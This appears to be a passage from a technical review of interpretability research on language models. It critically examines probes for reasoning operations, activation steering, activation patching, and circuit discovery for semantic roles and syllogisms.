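Reasoning steps are harder to label than roles, because a model's solution to a mathematics problem doesn't come divided into operations. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, had GPT-5 mark stretches of text, called spans, in solutions by Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 31B. They kept only solutions with correct answers, and used eight labels:

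| Operation | Example |
|---|---|
| Extraction | The problem says that two numbers add up to 10. |
| Direct mapping | "x is greater than 3" becomes x > 3. |
| Decomposition | Divide a heptagon into triangles to find its area. |
| Recall | The area of a circle is πr². |
| Deduction | x > 3 and x is an integer, so x ≥ 4. |
| Algebraic manipulation | x + y = 10, so y = 10 − x. |
| Arithmetic computation | 10 − 3 = 7 |
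| Final answer | Therefore x = 3 and y = 7. |

To check the labels, the researchers had three people label each of 84 spans. GPT-5 agreed with the human majority on 64 of them, or 76.2%, with the three spans that had no majority counted as disagreements. The labels are good enough for comparing averages, but many individual labels are debatable.

The probe works in several steps. The researchers took the activation at the middle token of each span, or the average over its tokens, and scaled it to length 1. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most, to reduce it to 128 dimensions. Next came linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses the labels to find directions that push the class averages apart relative to the spread within each class. Eight classes allow at most seven such directions. In this seven-dimensional space,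 the direction for deduction is:

d = (mean of deductions − mean of all other spans), scaled to length 1

A new span's deduction score is the dot product of its projected activation with d. Scores from the middle token separated the operations best in the middle layers of all three models. PCA alone, with averaged activations, reached an AUROC of 0.938 on Qwen3-8B, so the separation doesn't depend on LDA.

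Jeong and colleagues compared the full probe with two classifiers that did not use activations. One used only the span's position in the solution, and the other used the span's text, represented as word counts or TF-IDF, whichever did better. The table gives AUROC and then AUPRC, averaged over the eight operations.

| What the classifier reads | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
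| Position of the span | 0.718 / 0.279 | 0.708 / 0.269 | 0.751 / 0.311 |
| Words of the span | 0.849 / 0.549 | 0.854 / 0.562 | 0.802 / 0.466 |
| Averaged activations | 0.937 / 0.742 | 0.895 / 0.646 | 0.899 / 0.641 |

Activations give a higher AUROC than text in every model, but the advantage is only 0.041 for Qwen2.5-7B. Position doesn't explain the result either. AUROC for Qwen3-8B stayed between 0.916 and 0.973 in comparisons limited to spans from the same fifth of the solution.

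Three further tests address vocabulary:

- **Matched words.** For each span, the researchers found one with similar words but a different operation, and one with different words but the same operation. The probe's scores usually grouped spans by operation. The effect was clear for five operations, but uncertain for recall, algebraic manipulation and arithmetic.
- **Misleading words.** On spans containing words typical of another operation, AUROC was still 0.919 for Qwen3-8B and 0.884 for Qwen2.5-7B.
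- **Digits and formulas.** Among 49 spans with a similar density of mathematical symbols, average AUROC was 0.917. Arithmetic was the hardest to identify, with an AUPRC of 0.510 against 0.204 by chance.

The activations of common words such as "of", "so" and "the" also differed depending on the surrounding operation. Their scores overlapped in the early layers of Qwen3-8B and separated in the middle layers.

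Together these tests rule out a probe that only spots keywords, but they don't show that the activations carry information about the operation that the text lacks. GPT-5 assigned every label by reading the text, so a good enough text classifier could recover them without the activations. A baseline that counts the words in a span ignores their order and everything before the span, whereas activations reflect both. A fairer baseline would be a separate language model trained to label spans from the solution so far.

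### Describing an operation or executing it

At most positions in a span, the model has already written part of the step when the probe reads its activations. An activation halfway through "subtracting 3 from both sides gives" may indicate algebraic manipulation simply because the model has processed those words. The same problem affects *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which probed for addition, subtraction and multiplication at the end of each written step, when the text would usually have made the operation clear.

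In the models that Jeong and colleagues studied, an activation depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the activations and the probe's scores would be the same if a person had typed the same solution into the prompt. We therefore can't tell from a high score whether the model worked out a step or is reading it.

Jeong and colleagues' test on mistaken steps fits this reading. They took incorrect solutions by Qwen3-8B and had GPT-5 mark the spans that contained errors, such as wrong arithmetic or invalid logic. With averaged activations, the probe's AUROC was 0.955 on those spans and 0.971 on error-free spans from the same solutions. The probe detects failed deductions almost as well as successful ones, so its score is a poor indicator of whether the operation worked. The test isn't decisive evidence for this reading, because a model that miscalculates may still be calculating.

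The researchers also tested where the signal comes from. They reran Qwen3-8B on its own solutions and prevented the first token of a step from attending to the 30 tokens before it. The probe's score for the step's operation fell on average, significantly for five of the eight operations but not for deduction, algebraic manipulation or decomposition. A similar probe for types of discourse in a Harry Potter novel, such as questions and responses, showed no overall fall. The intervention shows that the representation at the start of a step depends on the preceding text, but this would be true whether the model was preparing to execute the operation or using context to interpret an ambiguous first word like "so". The test measured the probe's score, not the model's answer, so it doesn't show whether later layers respond to the direction at all.

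Reading activations before the step begins would remove the written description, but in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), activations generally revealed little about the reasoning to come. A probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half of the time for the next two tokens, and the probe could predict further ahead only on tasks with regular patterns. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) argues that even successful prediction doesn't prove planning, and gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict that model's future tokens although the task requires no planning. Similarly, a probe applied before a deduction begins might detect only that the model has just written the kind of sentence that deductions tend to follow.

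A better test would use cases where the description and the execution disagree. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) did something similar for objects that move between boxes. One set of probes predicted whether the text had mentioned an object, and another predicted whether the object was in a particular box at the end. If someone takes a watch out of the box, the two labels differ, because the text has mentioned the watch but the box no longer contains it.

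For arithmetic, a researcher could compare solutions in which "10 − 3 =" appears for the first time with solutions in which "10 − 3 = 7" has already appeared. The words just before the answer are identical, but in the second case the model can copy the 7. A probe that responds equally to both is probably recognising the written subtraction. A response only when the model has to calculate would be much better evidence that the probe detects execution, provided it isn't just detecting the repetition.

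## Testing whether a readable direction changes the answer

In steering, researchers push the activation along a direction while the model runs and see whether the answer changes. This is the simplest way to test whether later layers respond to a direction that a probe can read.

### Pushing along a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction u, scaled to length 1, to the activation at one layer and token position:

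new h = h + λu

The number λ sets the size of the push, and the later layers then run as usual. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) measures how much the push changes the margin, which is the model's score for the correct token minus its highest score for any other token. If the margin is −0.5 before the push and 0.3 after it, the effect is 0.8, and the model's answer has changed from wrong to right.

Almost any push disturbs the model a little. Researchers therefore also push along random directions, with the same λ at the same layer and position, and compare:

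z = (effect − average random effect) / standard deviation of the random effects

Suppose random pushes change the margin by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04. An effect of 0.05 gives z = 1, which is unremarkable, while an effect of 0.17 gives z = 4.

Random directions are a fairly weak control. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any given direction, so a random push barely moves the activation along the directions a model uses. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds two stricter controls. One builds a direction from the same examples after shuffling their labels. The other matches the steering push in how much it disturbs the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. The real steering directions had an average gain of 0.124, while all the controls stayed near zero.

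A direction can pass such tests and still not carry the intended meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built directions from multiple-choice questions about social norms, in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". With the same letters at test time, steering raised the target answer's margin by 4.63 more than random pushes did. They then reassigned the letters, so that A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", without changing the directions. The effect was still 3.00 when measured by the old letters, but −0.33 when measured by meaning. The directions mostly favoured letters, and comparing them with random pushes can't show this. On another dataset, Social Chemistry 101, the effect followed the meaning more than the letter. A direction for modus ponens could likewise favour the word "yes" if that is the correct answer in all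 its training examples.

### How large a push is too large

A dose-response curve plots the effect of a push along the direction against the size of the push, λ. If later layers use the direction, the effect should grow roughly in proportion to λ when λ is small. A curve that stays flat over a wide range of λ suggests that they don't use it.

Whether a range of pushes is wide depends on how much activations normally vary along the direction. If their component along u lies between −2 and 2 on ordinary text, a push of 1 usually keeps it in that range, but a push of 100 never does. Most Transformers also rescale activations, so a very large push weakens everything else in them. If a push of 100 is added at right angles to an activation of length 10, rescaling leaves the original content at about a tenth of its usual strength. The answer may then change because most of the signal from the question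 is gone.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, added function vectors to activations on prompts whose worked examples they had scrambled. A function vector is a direction that specifies which task a model should perform. Researchers build it from activations on prompts with intact examples, such as English words and their Spanish translations. Vectors about as long as the natural difference between activations on scrambled and intact prompts had little effect. The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural difference in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model.

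Copying the real activation from the intact prompt into that one layer also failed, producing less than 2% of the gain from copying activations at that layer and every later one. So the large push changes the answer without recreating a state that the model reaches by itself. The researchers had chosen tasks and layers where steering was strong, so these ratios may not be typical.

The same paper includes an edit that behaves much more like a change to a reasoning step. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They then changed one bit of the state inside the activation without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the Qwen model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for edits in random subspaces. When the researchers swapped the next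 move for another, the result usually changed to match, which would not happen if the edit simply pushed the model toward a fixed answer.

### Readable early, but hard to steer

Xun asked when during training a readable direction becomes useful for steering. The study covers six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. In its four task families, the correct answer competes with, for example, distracting cues or a learned expectation. For each combination, Xun trained a linear probe and pushed the activation along the probe's weight vector.

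The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model from step 1,000 onward. The models' own answer scores improved much more slowly. In the 12-billion-parameter model, their AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.909, passing 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. Steering had no clear effect (z between −2 and 2) in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering toward the answer made it less likely. The one clear improvement was in the largest model at step 8,000 (z = 2.49), and it had disappeared by step 16,000. If z follows a normal distribution, about two of the 48 combinations should fall outside that range by chance, so five is not many, although the cluster of early negative effects is harder to attribute to chance.

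Xun concludes that models represent a variable well before it affects their answers, and that larger models don't close the gap any faster. There are several reasons to be cautious about this.

After 1,000 steps, the probes are near-perfect even though the larger models' own answers are close to chance, so the probes may be detecting something obvious in the wording. Probing an untrained model would be a useful comparison. Steering fails when a model can't yet do the task, which is unsurprising because there may be no later computation to steer. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the late checkpoints of the larger models.

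The size of the push is another problem. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the typical size of the activation's component along the probe direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training. A push of 1 is about 26 times the typical value at the start and less than half of it at the end. Xun reports flat dose-response curves wherever steering had no clear effect, but this rules out the possibility that the pushes were too small only if the largest were well above 2. The growth also may not show that the model represents the variable increasingly strongly, as Xun suggests, because activations may have grown in general and the measure includes any constant component that all inputs share.

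The effects are also tiny. No push of 1 changed the margin by more than 0.016 in any model, while a typical random push in the largest model changed it by about 0.033. These numbers are hard to reconcile with that model's z of 2.49, unless the random pushes mostly shifted the margin the same way or Xun pooled the results differently for z.

A probe's weight vector may be a poor direction in which to push an activation. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (signal + noise, noise). The best probe subtracts the second from the first and recovers the signal exactly, so its direction is (1, −1). But on average, inputs with different signals differ only in the first coordinate, along (1, 0). If a later layer uses only the first coordinate, a push of length 1 along the probe's direction changes that coordinate by about 0.71. The push also changes the second coordinate by about −0.71, which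 has no effect on that layer.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this kind of difference in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness, the best reading direction had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference between class averages. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. A loss of this size would weaken Xun's effects but not reduce them to zero. But Sadeghi and Becker calculated their directions with a formula, and a trained probe like Xun's could do worse. Choosing the direction differently doesn't always help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven methods, including the difference between averages. In small evaluations, the outputs changed, but not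 in the intended way.

Xun's replication on OLMo-2, another family of models with public checkpoints, found the same pattern in weaker form. It covered only two model sizes, which counted as weak support at best under a rule set in advance. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) had already followed steering through training, though Xun believed nobody had. It found that a model could express anger before researchers could steer it toward anger, but steering started to work later in training.

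### Steering that repairs answers in the same models

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found much stronger effects in Pythia models. Their prompts assign a word to each of several names, add distracting text, and then ask for the word assigned to one of the names. When the model answers wrongly, they push the activation away from the model's answer and toward the answer that a probe decodes. In a second condition, they push toward the correct answer, regardless of what the probe decodes. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each push corrected.

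| Model and training step | Toward the correct answer | Toward the probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion, step 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 1.4 billion, step 8,000 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| 1.4 billion, step 143,000 | 89% | 64% | 8% |
| 6.9 billion, step 1,000 | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| 6.9 billion, step 8,000 | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| 6.9 billion, step 143,000 | 87% | 55% | 8% |

At step 8,000, the smaller model already responds strongly to steering toward the correct answer. Poor probe readings could therefore explain much of the weak result for probe-guided steering at that step. Probe-guided steering also has to avoid changing answers that are already correct. Over all trials, it lowered the smaller model's accuracy slightly at step 8,000, from 25.5% to 23.8%, but raised it from 32.3% to 75.3% at the end of training.

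So some probe directions in Pythia do affect the answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha use different tasks from Xun's and a different size of shift, moving the activation along the direction by half the activation's full length. A shift that large shows that the direction can change the answer, but it is much weaker evidence that the model uses the direction without intervention.

### A correct probe and a wrong answer

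In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) studied causal questions whose evidence contradicts common sense, such as a story in which smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a linear probe on questions where the evidence and common sense agree, then applied it unchanged to 80 questions where they conflict. The probe recovered the answer that the evidence supports with at least about 97% accuracy in every model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models' yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 53% of the time. Ding and Zhang think the models encode the right answer but fail to express it.

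Steering gives little evidence that the direction changes the answer. Steering by up to two standard deviations along it changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Removing the direction near the end of Qwen2.5-7B, however, erased 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for a question and for its reversed version. But that close to the output, the direction may simply separate "yes" from "no".

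Ding and Zhang also took 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong and replaced the whole activation at layer 27 with one from a matched commonsense question. This corrected 57% of the answers, clearly more than activations from random inputs did. But each question had only two possible answers, so an edit that made the model answer at random would correct about half. Layer 27 is also at the end of this 28-layer model, so the edit may have mostly copied the other question's answer.

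Changing the answer format raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.263 on the ordinary yes-or-no question to 0.988 when it chose between two causal arrows labelled A and B. This is consistent with the model having the information, although choosing the direction of an arrow is a slightly different task from judging whether one thing caused another. The probe may also have had an easier task. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that its labels partly coincide with the format of the question, and probes trained on one wording averaged only 67% accuracy on others.

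### Lost information or a wrong top answer

A gap of nearly 50 points could suggest that the model loses the information on the way to its output. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) make a formal argument of this kind in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. They asked models to recall a value from earlier in a long prompt. When Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong value, a probe recovered the right one 74% of the time, against 2% by chance. They argue that if a probe's output carries more information about the right value than the model's choice does, the model is provably failing to use information it has.

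Ravulapalli and Chadha reply that the model's choice is only the highest of its answer scores, and the other scores carry information as well. In their example, Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the final activation contains Z exactly. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2:

| Z | Score for answer 0 | Score for answer 1 | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
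| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model always answers 0, so it is right half the time, while a probe on the activation is right every time. Z can also be read from the second score, which is −2 in one case and −1 in the other. The scores therefore keep the full bit about Z that the activation carries, but the top answer carries none of it. Adding 1.5 to the second score would correct the model's bias against answer 1 and make every answer right.

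In general, the remaining uncertainty H about Z can only stay the same or grow at each stage:

H(Z given the activation) ≤ H(Z given the scores) ≤ H(Z given the top answer)

Karim and colleagues prove an inequality that compares only the first stage with the last, so it does not show whether the loss happens before or after the model computes its scores. Finding out requires training one decoder on the final activation and another on the answer scores, then comparing them on the same items.

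Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this with Pythia-1.4B. On 193 errors at the end of training, the decoder of activations was right 14.0% of the time and the decoder of scores 18.1%. Their log losses differed by only 0.007 (95% interval −0.179 to 0.162), so the test found no sign of lost information. But the test was weak because neither decoder, trained on 20 examples per word, did clearly better than the 16.7% expected from guessing among the six candidate words in each prompt.

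The yes-or-no failures in *Causal Tongue-Tie* could be a bias of the same kind, but Ding and Zhang have some evidence against the simplest version. They tried Platt scaling, which refits the slope and cut-off that turn scores into answers. It would have completely fixed the model in the example, but it hardly helped with these failures. The scores might still contain the answer in a more complex form, and a trained decoder could test this.

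### Steering toward an answer that probes can't read

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) found that some directions change the output even though the tested probes can't find the answer in the activations. Nadaf had expected the opposite. The experiments used function vectors for 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nadaf used the logit lens to read the answers, applying the model's own output matrix to activations from earlier layers.

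A task counted as steerable if the vector produced the correct answer more than 10% of the time. It counted as readable if, at some layer, the lens ranked the correct token in its top ten on more than 10% of examples. Of the 72 task-model pairs, ten were steerable but not readable, and only three were readable but not steerable. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, steering reached 88% accuracy and the lens at most 5.6%. A small nonlinear probe, with a control for memorisation, recovered the answer in five of the ten pairs that were steerable but not readable.

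This may be because the function vector and the lens concern different variables. The vector seems to carry the instruction to name the capital, whereas the lens is used to detect the answer, "Paris". The vectors worked best in fairly early layers, where the model may not have retrieved the capital yet. The lens was also applied to prompts without steering or worked examples, on which the model may never start the task. Nadaf credits a related observation to Eric Todd and colleagues, whose *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024) reported that the tokens a function vector promotes are not enough to reconstruct a working vector.

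The scoring probably exaggerates the gap as well. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, but the lens was scored on one specific token at one position. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's prediction for the next token. Even after steering, the lens gave the capital in at most 7.8% of cases in Llama-3.1-8B, although 88% of the generated answers counted as correct. The model must usually have produced some other token first, or split the name into tokens differently. Three of the ten cases come from a task that asks for a word's first letter, and a single letter can easily appear by accident in three tokens. Scoring the steered output and the lens on the same token would show how many of the ten cases remain.

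## Tracing the layers and components that carry roles and inferences

Steering can push a model into a state that no text would produce. Activation patching reduces this risk by using activations that the model computed itself. The researcher runs the model on two inputs with different answers, then copies an activation from one run into the other. If the answer changes, it depended on something in that activation.

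### Copying an activation between two runs

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *Reasoning circuits in language models*, applied patching to syllogisms. Their clean input is "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", which should continue with C. The corrupted input replaces the second B with an unrelated letter, such as D, so C no longer follows. They measured the model's score for C minus its score for B. The procedure takes three runs (the numbers here are invented):

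1. Run the model on the clean input and save its activations. The score difference is 2.
2. Run it on the corrupted input. The score difference is −1.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but replace one activation, such as one head's output at one token, with its clean value. The score difference rises to 1.

Patching has moved the score by 2 out of a possible 3, so this activation restores two thirds of the effect.

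Researchers also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the results can differ. Suppose two heads can each supply the answer alone. Restoring either one in the corrupted run brings the answer back, but corrupting either one in the clean run leaves the answer unchanged, because the other still supplies it.

### Estimating the effect of every connection

A circuit consists of nodes, which are attention heads and feed-forward layers, and the edges between them. Each node's input is the sum of earlier nodes' outputs, so a researcher can change what node u sends to node v without changing what u sends elsewhere. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). Patching them one at a time would take that many runs for each example.

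Edge attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass computes gradients, which indicate how fast the loss (a measure of error) changes as the input to each node changes. For the edge from u to v:

estimated change in loss = (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (gradient at the input of v)

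This approximation assumes that the loss changes along a straight line, and it fails where the loss is flat. Suppose the loss depends on a single number z, and equals 1 − z when z is below 1 and 0 otherwise. If z is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, patching raises the loss from 0 to 1. But the slope at z = 3 is zero, so the estimated change is −3 × 0 = 0.

Hanna and colleagues addressed this problem by adding integrated gradients, which average the slope over a path between the two inputs. Their method, known as EAP-IG, works as follows:

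1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted inputs, and save the output of every node.
2. Blend the token embeddings of the two inputs in several steps, ending with the clean input.
3. Run the model on each blend and compute the gradient at the input of every node.
4. For each edge, average the gradients at v and take the dot product with the change in u's output.
5. Build the circuit from edges with large absolute scores.

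If z changes evenly along the path, the five steps give it the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is −1 at the first value and 0 at the other four, so it averages −0.2. The estimate is −3 × −0.2 = 0.6, much closer to the true effect of 1.

### Faithfulness

To test a circuit, researchers run the model on the clean input but give every edge outside the circuit its corrupted value. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's performance survives:

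faithfulness = (circuit score − empty score) / (full score − empty score)

The full score comes from the intact model on the clean input, and the empty score from a run in which every edge is corrupted. For example, after "The keys on the cabinet", a model should prefer plural verbs. Let the score be the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones. If the full score is 0.6, the empty score from "The key on the cabinet" is −0.4 and the circuit scores 0.4, then:

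faithfulness = (0.4 + 0.4) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.8

The value can fall below 0 or exceed 1. It becomes unreliable when the full and empty scores are close, because dividing by a small difference magnifies noise. An average of 0.8 doesn't mean that the circuit gives the model's answer 80% of the time, so *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) also reports how often the circuit and the full model choose the same token.

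A faithful circuit can still omit relevant components, including some that work against the right answer. It may also be only one of several faithful circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a median faithfulness of 0.90 for EAP-IG circuits with 5% of a model's edges. But EAP-IG finds noticeably different circuits on a new sample of the same kind of data, according to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026). In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), changing only the names in the sentences altered the circuits that the older gradient method found.

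Better approximations wouldn't entirely solve this. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that an edge's importance varies from input to input even when researchers measure it by exact patching. With a cut-off such as "the top 200 edges", small differences in average importance then produce different circuits. A stable core may remain while the less important edges change, but a list of heads from one dataset is best treated as an estimate.

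Most automatic methods also add up an edge's scores over all token positions, so an edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of 0 and drops out. In GPT-2 small, Haklay and colleagues found that preventing this cancellation replaced 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while changing only the data sample replaced 3.9%.

### Circuits for semantic roles

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, used EAP-IG to search for circuits behind eight roles: beneficiary, instrument, goal, source, path, location, time and topic. They studied Pythia models with 14 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 1 billion. Their prompts stop just before the noun that fills the role:

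- "The courier delivered the package to the" should continue with "office", a goal.
- "The courier delivered the package with the" should continue with "truck", an instrument.

The researchers call these role-cross minimal pairs. Both prompts have the same number of tokens, and a pair stays in the dataset only if the model's top guess is right for both. This left roughly 6,000 to 8,000 pairs per model. For each role, Aljaafari and colleagues kept the 200 edges with the highest absolute scores and measured a node's importance by adding up the absolute scores of its retained edges.

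In Pythia-1B, the top 20 nodes held 89.7% to 91.7% of the total importance for the four roles in the main results. The published abstract has a different node count, reporting 89% to 92% "within 28 nodes". The paper presents this concentration as evidence that the model handles each role in a few places.

However, the total includes only the retained edges, which connect 31 to 36 nodes. The top 20 nodes would therefore hold 56% to 65% of the total even if every node were equally important. At an earlier stage, the researchers divide each score by the total for the whole model, but this doesn't change their share because the divisor cancels out.

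The percentage therefore doesn't measure how much of the model's total attribution the circuit captures. Pythia-1B has about 27,500 edges by Hanna and colleagues' counting method, and 200 edges are 0.7% of them. If the retained edges had an average score of 50 and the discarded edges an average of 1, the discarded edges would hold 73% of the total.

Faithfulness is better evidence of localisation. At the end of training, it was about 0.64 for the instrument role and 0.78 for the location role, so fewer than 1% of the edges preserve most of the effect, though they miss a substantial part.

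### Predicting a noun from a preposition

The paired prompts differ only in the preposition, so any difference that EAP-IG detects must originate there. Each role has its own list of nouns, such as tools for instruments or places and people for goals, chosen to be likely in that role and unlikely in the others. A model could therefore pass by learning that "office" often follows "to the" and "hammer" often follows "with the", without relating either noun to the event.

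In the prompt "The driver sent the wall to the", the words "driver" and "wall" are of little use in predicting the answer, "office". Keeping only the pairs that the model gets right probably makes this problem worse, because it favours the most predictable combinations of preposition and noun. Aljaafari and colleagues themselves describe the goal and path circuits as "lexical pattern matching".

They did test other wordings for two roles, changing "with the" to "using the" or "by the", and "in the" to "at the" or "near the". Faithfulness rose by 0.02 for instrument and fell by 0.05 for location. This is evidence that the circuits aren't tied to one preposition. But "using the" suggests a tool just as strongly as "with the", so the test doesn't show that the model is assigning roles.

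A more informative test would keep the preposition and change the event. A tool is likely after "The carpenter hit the nail with the", while a person is likely after "The carpenter had lunch with the". Since "with the" is the same in both, the model has to use the rest of the sentence to predict the next word. Even this test would leave out agents and themes, the roles that determine who did what to whom, which the existing pairs hold constant.

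The circuits may also be less specific to each role than their low to moderate overlap suggests. Two late attention heads in Pythia-1B appear in at least seven of the eight circuits. Perhaps they carry information about the preposition to the final "the", which would be useful for any role.

The overlap between models is harder to interpret. For each pair of models, the researchers listed each model's top 30 nodes and divided the number of nodes on both lists by the number on at least one. The result ranged from 24% for the two smaller Pythia models to 51% for Pythia-1B and Llama. For edges, it was only 11% to 17%.

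Heads within a layer have no natural order, so head 5 in one model has no special relation to head 5 in another. Feed-forward layers are easier to match by number, and they could account for much of the overlap. Pythia-1B and Llama each have 16. If both lists contained all 16, plus the input and output nodes, and had nothing else in common, the overlap would be 18/42, or 43%.

### Which comes first, structure or use?

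Aljaafari and colleagues also followed the circuits through training and concluded that a circuit's structure settles before the model depends on it. They count a circuit as settled when at least 15 of its top 20 nodes stay the same from one checkpoint to the next, and as indispensable when removing it consistently harms performance. The table gives the training steps at which each happened, with a dash where the paper reports no value.

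| Role | Indispensable, Pythia-1B | Settled, Pythia-1B | Indispensable, Pythia-14M | Settled, Pythia-14M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 512 |
| Instrument | 32 | 128 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Path | 64 | 1,000 | – | – |
| Location | 128 | 128 | 1,000 | 512 |
| Time | 512 | 5,000 | 71,000 | 512 |
| Source | 512 | 5,000 | – | – |
| Topic | 512 | 5,000 | – | – |
| Beneficiary | never | 50,000 | – | – |

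The results for Pythia-1B contradict the conclusion. Six circuits become indispensable before they settle, the location circuit does both at the same step, and the beneficiary circuit never meets the criterion for indispensability. Only the Pythia-14M results offer some support, as three of the four role circuits settle before they become indispensable.

The definition of indispensability is also inconsistent. The paper's algorithm labels a circuit indispensable when the full model outperforms the circuit alone at two or more consecutive checkpoints. A circuit that lacks half of what the task requires would meet this criterion, so meeting it shows that a circuit is insufficient, not that it is necessary. The zeros in the table are also suspect, because at step 0 the model is untrained and can't do the task, so no circuit can be indispensable for it. The data therefore don't establish either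 order.

### A circuit for syllogisms

Kim and colleagues studied GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 384 attention heads, on 90 syllogisms with letters as terms. They combined patching with an inspection of what individual heads attend to and write. For "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", Kim and colleagues propose four stages:

1. Heads in the early and middle layers push the answer toward B, which would just repeat the first premise.
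2. At the second B, four heads detect that this letter has appeared before.
3. At C, head 10 in layer 11 attends to the second B and writes a vector that lowers the score for B.
4. Later heads carry information from C to the last token, and the score for C overtakes the score for B.

The head's weights provide independent evidence for the third stage. For each of the 26 letters, the researchers calculated how attending to it would affect the model's output. The head consistently lowered the score of the letter it attended to.

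They tested the circuit by mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average. Removing the circuit's heads one after another reduced the model's preference for C. Restoring only the circuit's heads, with all the others removed, brought the preference back to its original level. Both results held when they used numbers for the terms or changed "All ... are" to "Each ... is". So the circuit was necessary, and sufficient among the attention heads. They left the feed-forward layers intact throughout, so those layers may also be necessary.

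This mechanism resembles elimination more than deduction, since it suppresses the repeated term and leaves the other one. For example, "All A are B" and "All C are B" do not determine whether A are C, but a model that only suppresses repeated terms might still answer C. Kim and colleagues also distinguish the mechanism from the systematic use of logical rules.

Their test on all 15 unconditionally valid types of syllogism can't rule out elimination, because the repeated term is the wrong answer in every one, but it does show that the mechanism isn't general. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four types on which the model's accuracy reached 60% (the range was 67% to 84%), and for one on which it was 43%. All five contain only affirmative statements. Guessing would give 50%, because the model only had to prefer one term to another. For "No A are B. All C are B. Therefore, no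 A are", the model preferred the correct answer, C, only 4% of the time. It usually favoured B, which repeats the first premise.

### The influence of world knowledge

The researchers then replaced the letters with words. Some arguments had true premises, such as "All men are humans" and "All humans are mortal", while others had a false one, such as "All people are blond". The circuit was necessary for both sets but sufficient only when the premises were true, so other heads affect the answer when an argument conflicts with ordinary knowledge.

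They also changed the subject, A, which shouldn't affect the choice between B and C. With letters, the preference for C didn't change on average. With words, it fell by 0.66, though the effect varied widely (standard deviation 1.27). We would expect this difference if the model partly relies on associations such as the one between "men" and "mortal". But changing the subject can also make a premise false or strange, so the test doesn't separate associations from other effects of meaning.

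Suppression also occurred at C in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and Llama 3.2 1B, but at the last token in two Qwen2.5 models. Pythia-1B chose the right letter only 30% of the time despite having what the researchers call a compatible pattern, so the pattern does not guarantee that a model completes the inference.

### Reasoning in the middle layers

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, tested a broader proposal that abstract reasoning takes place mainly in the middle layers. They used patterns such as "cat dog dog cat", which follows the rule ABBA. They trained linear probes to identify the rule from what each layer adds to the residual stream, then tested the probes on different words, such as "oil pig pig oil". The probes transferred best in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B. The last visible word was harder to identify there, so the probes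 were probably detecting the pattern rather than the words.

The researchers then skipped one layer at a time on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and measured how much the later layers' contributions changed. Skipping middle layers changed them the most. In Gemma3-12B, they ranked attention heads by a statistical measure of how each head's activity combines with that of other heads. Removing the top-ranked heads reduced accuracy faster than removing random heads.

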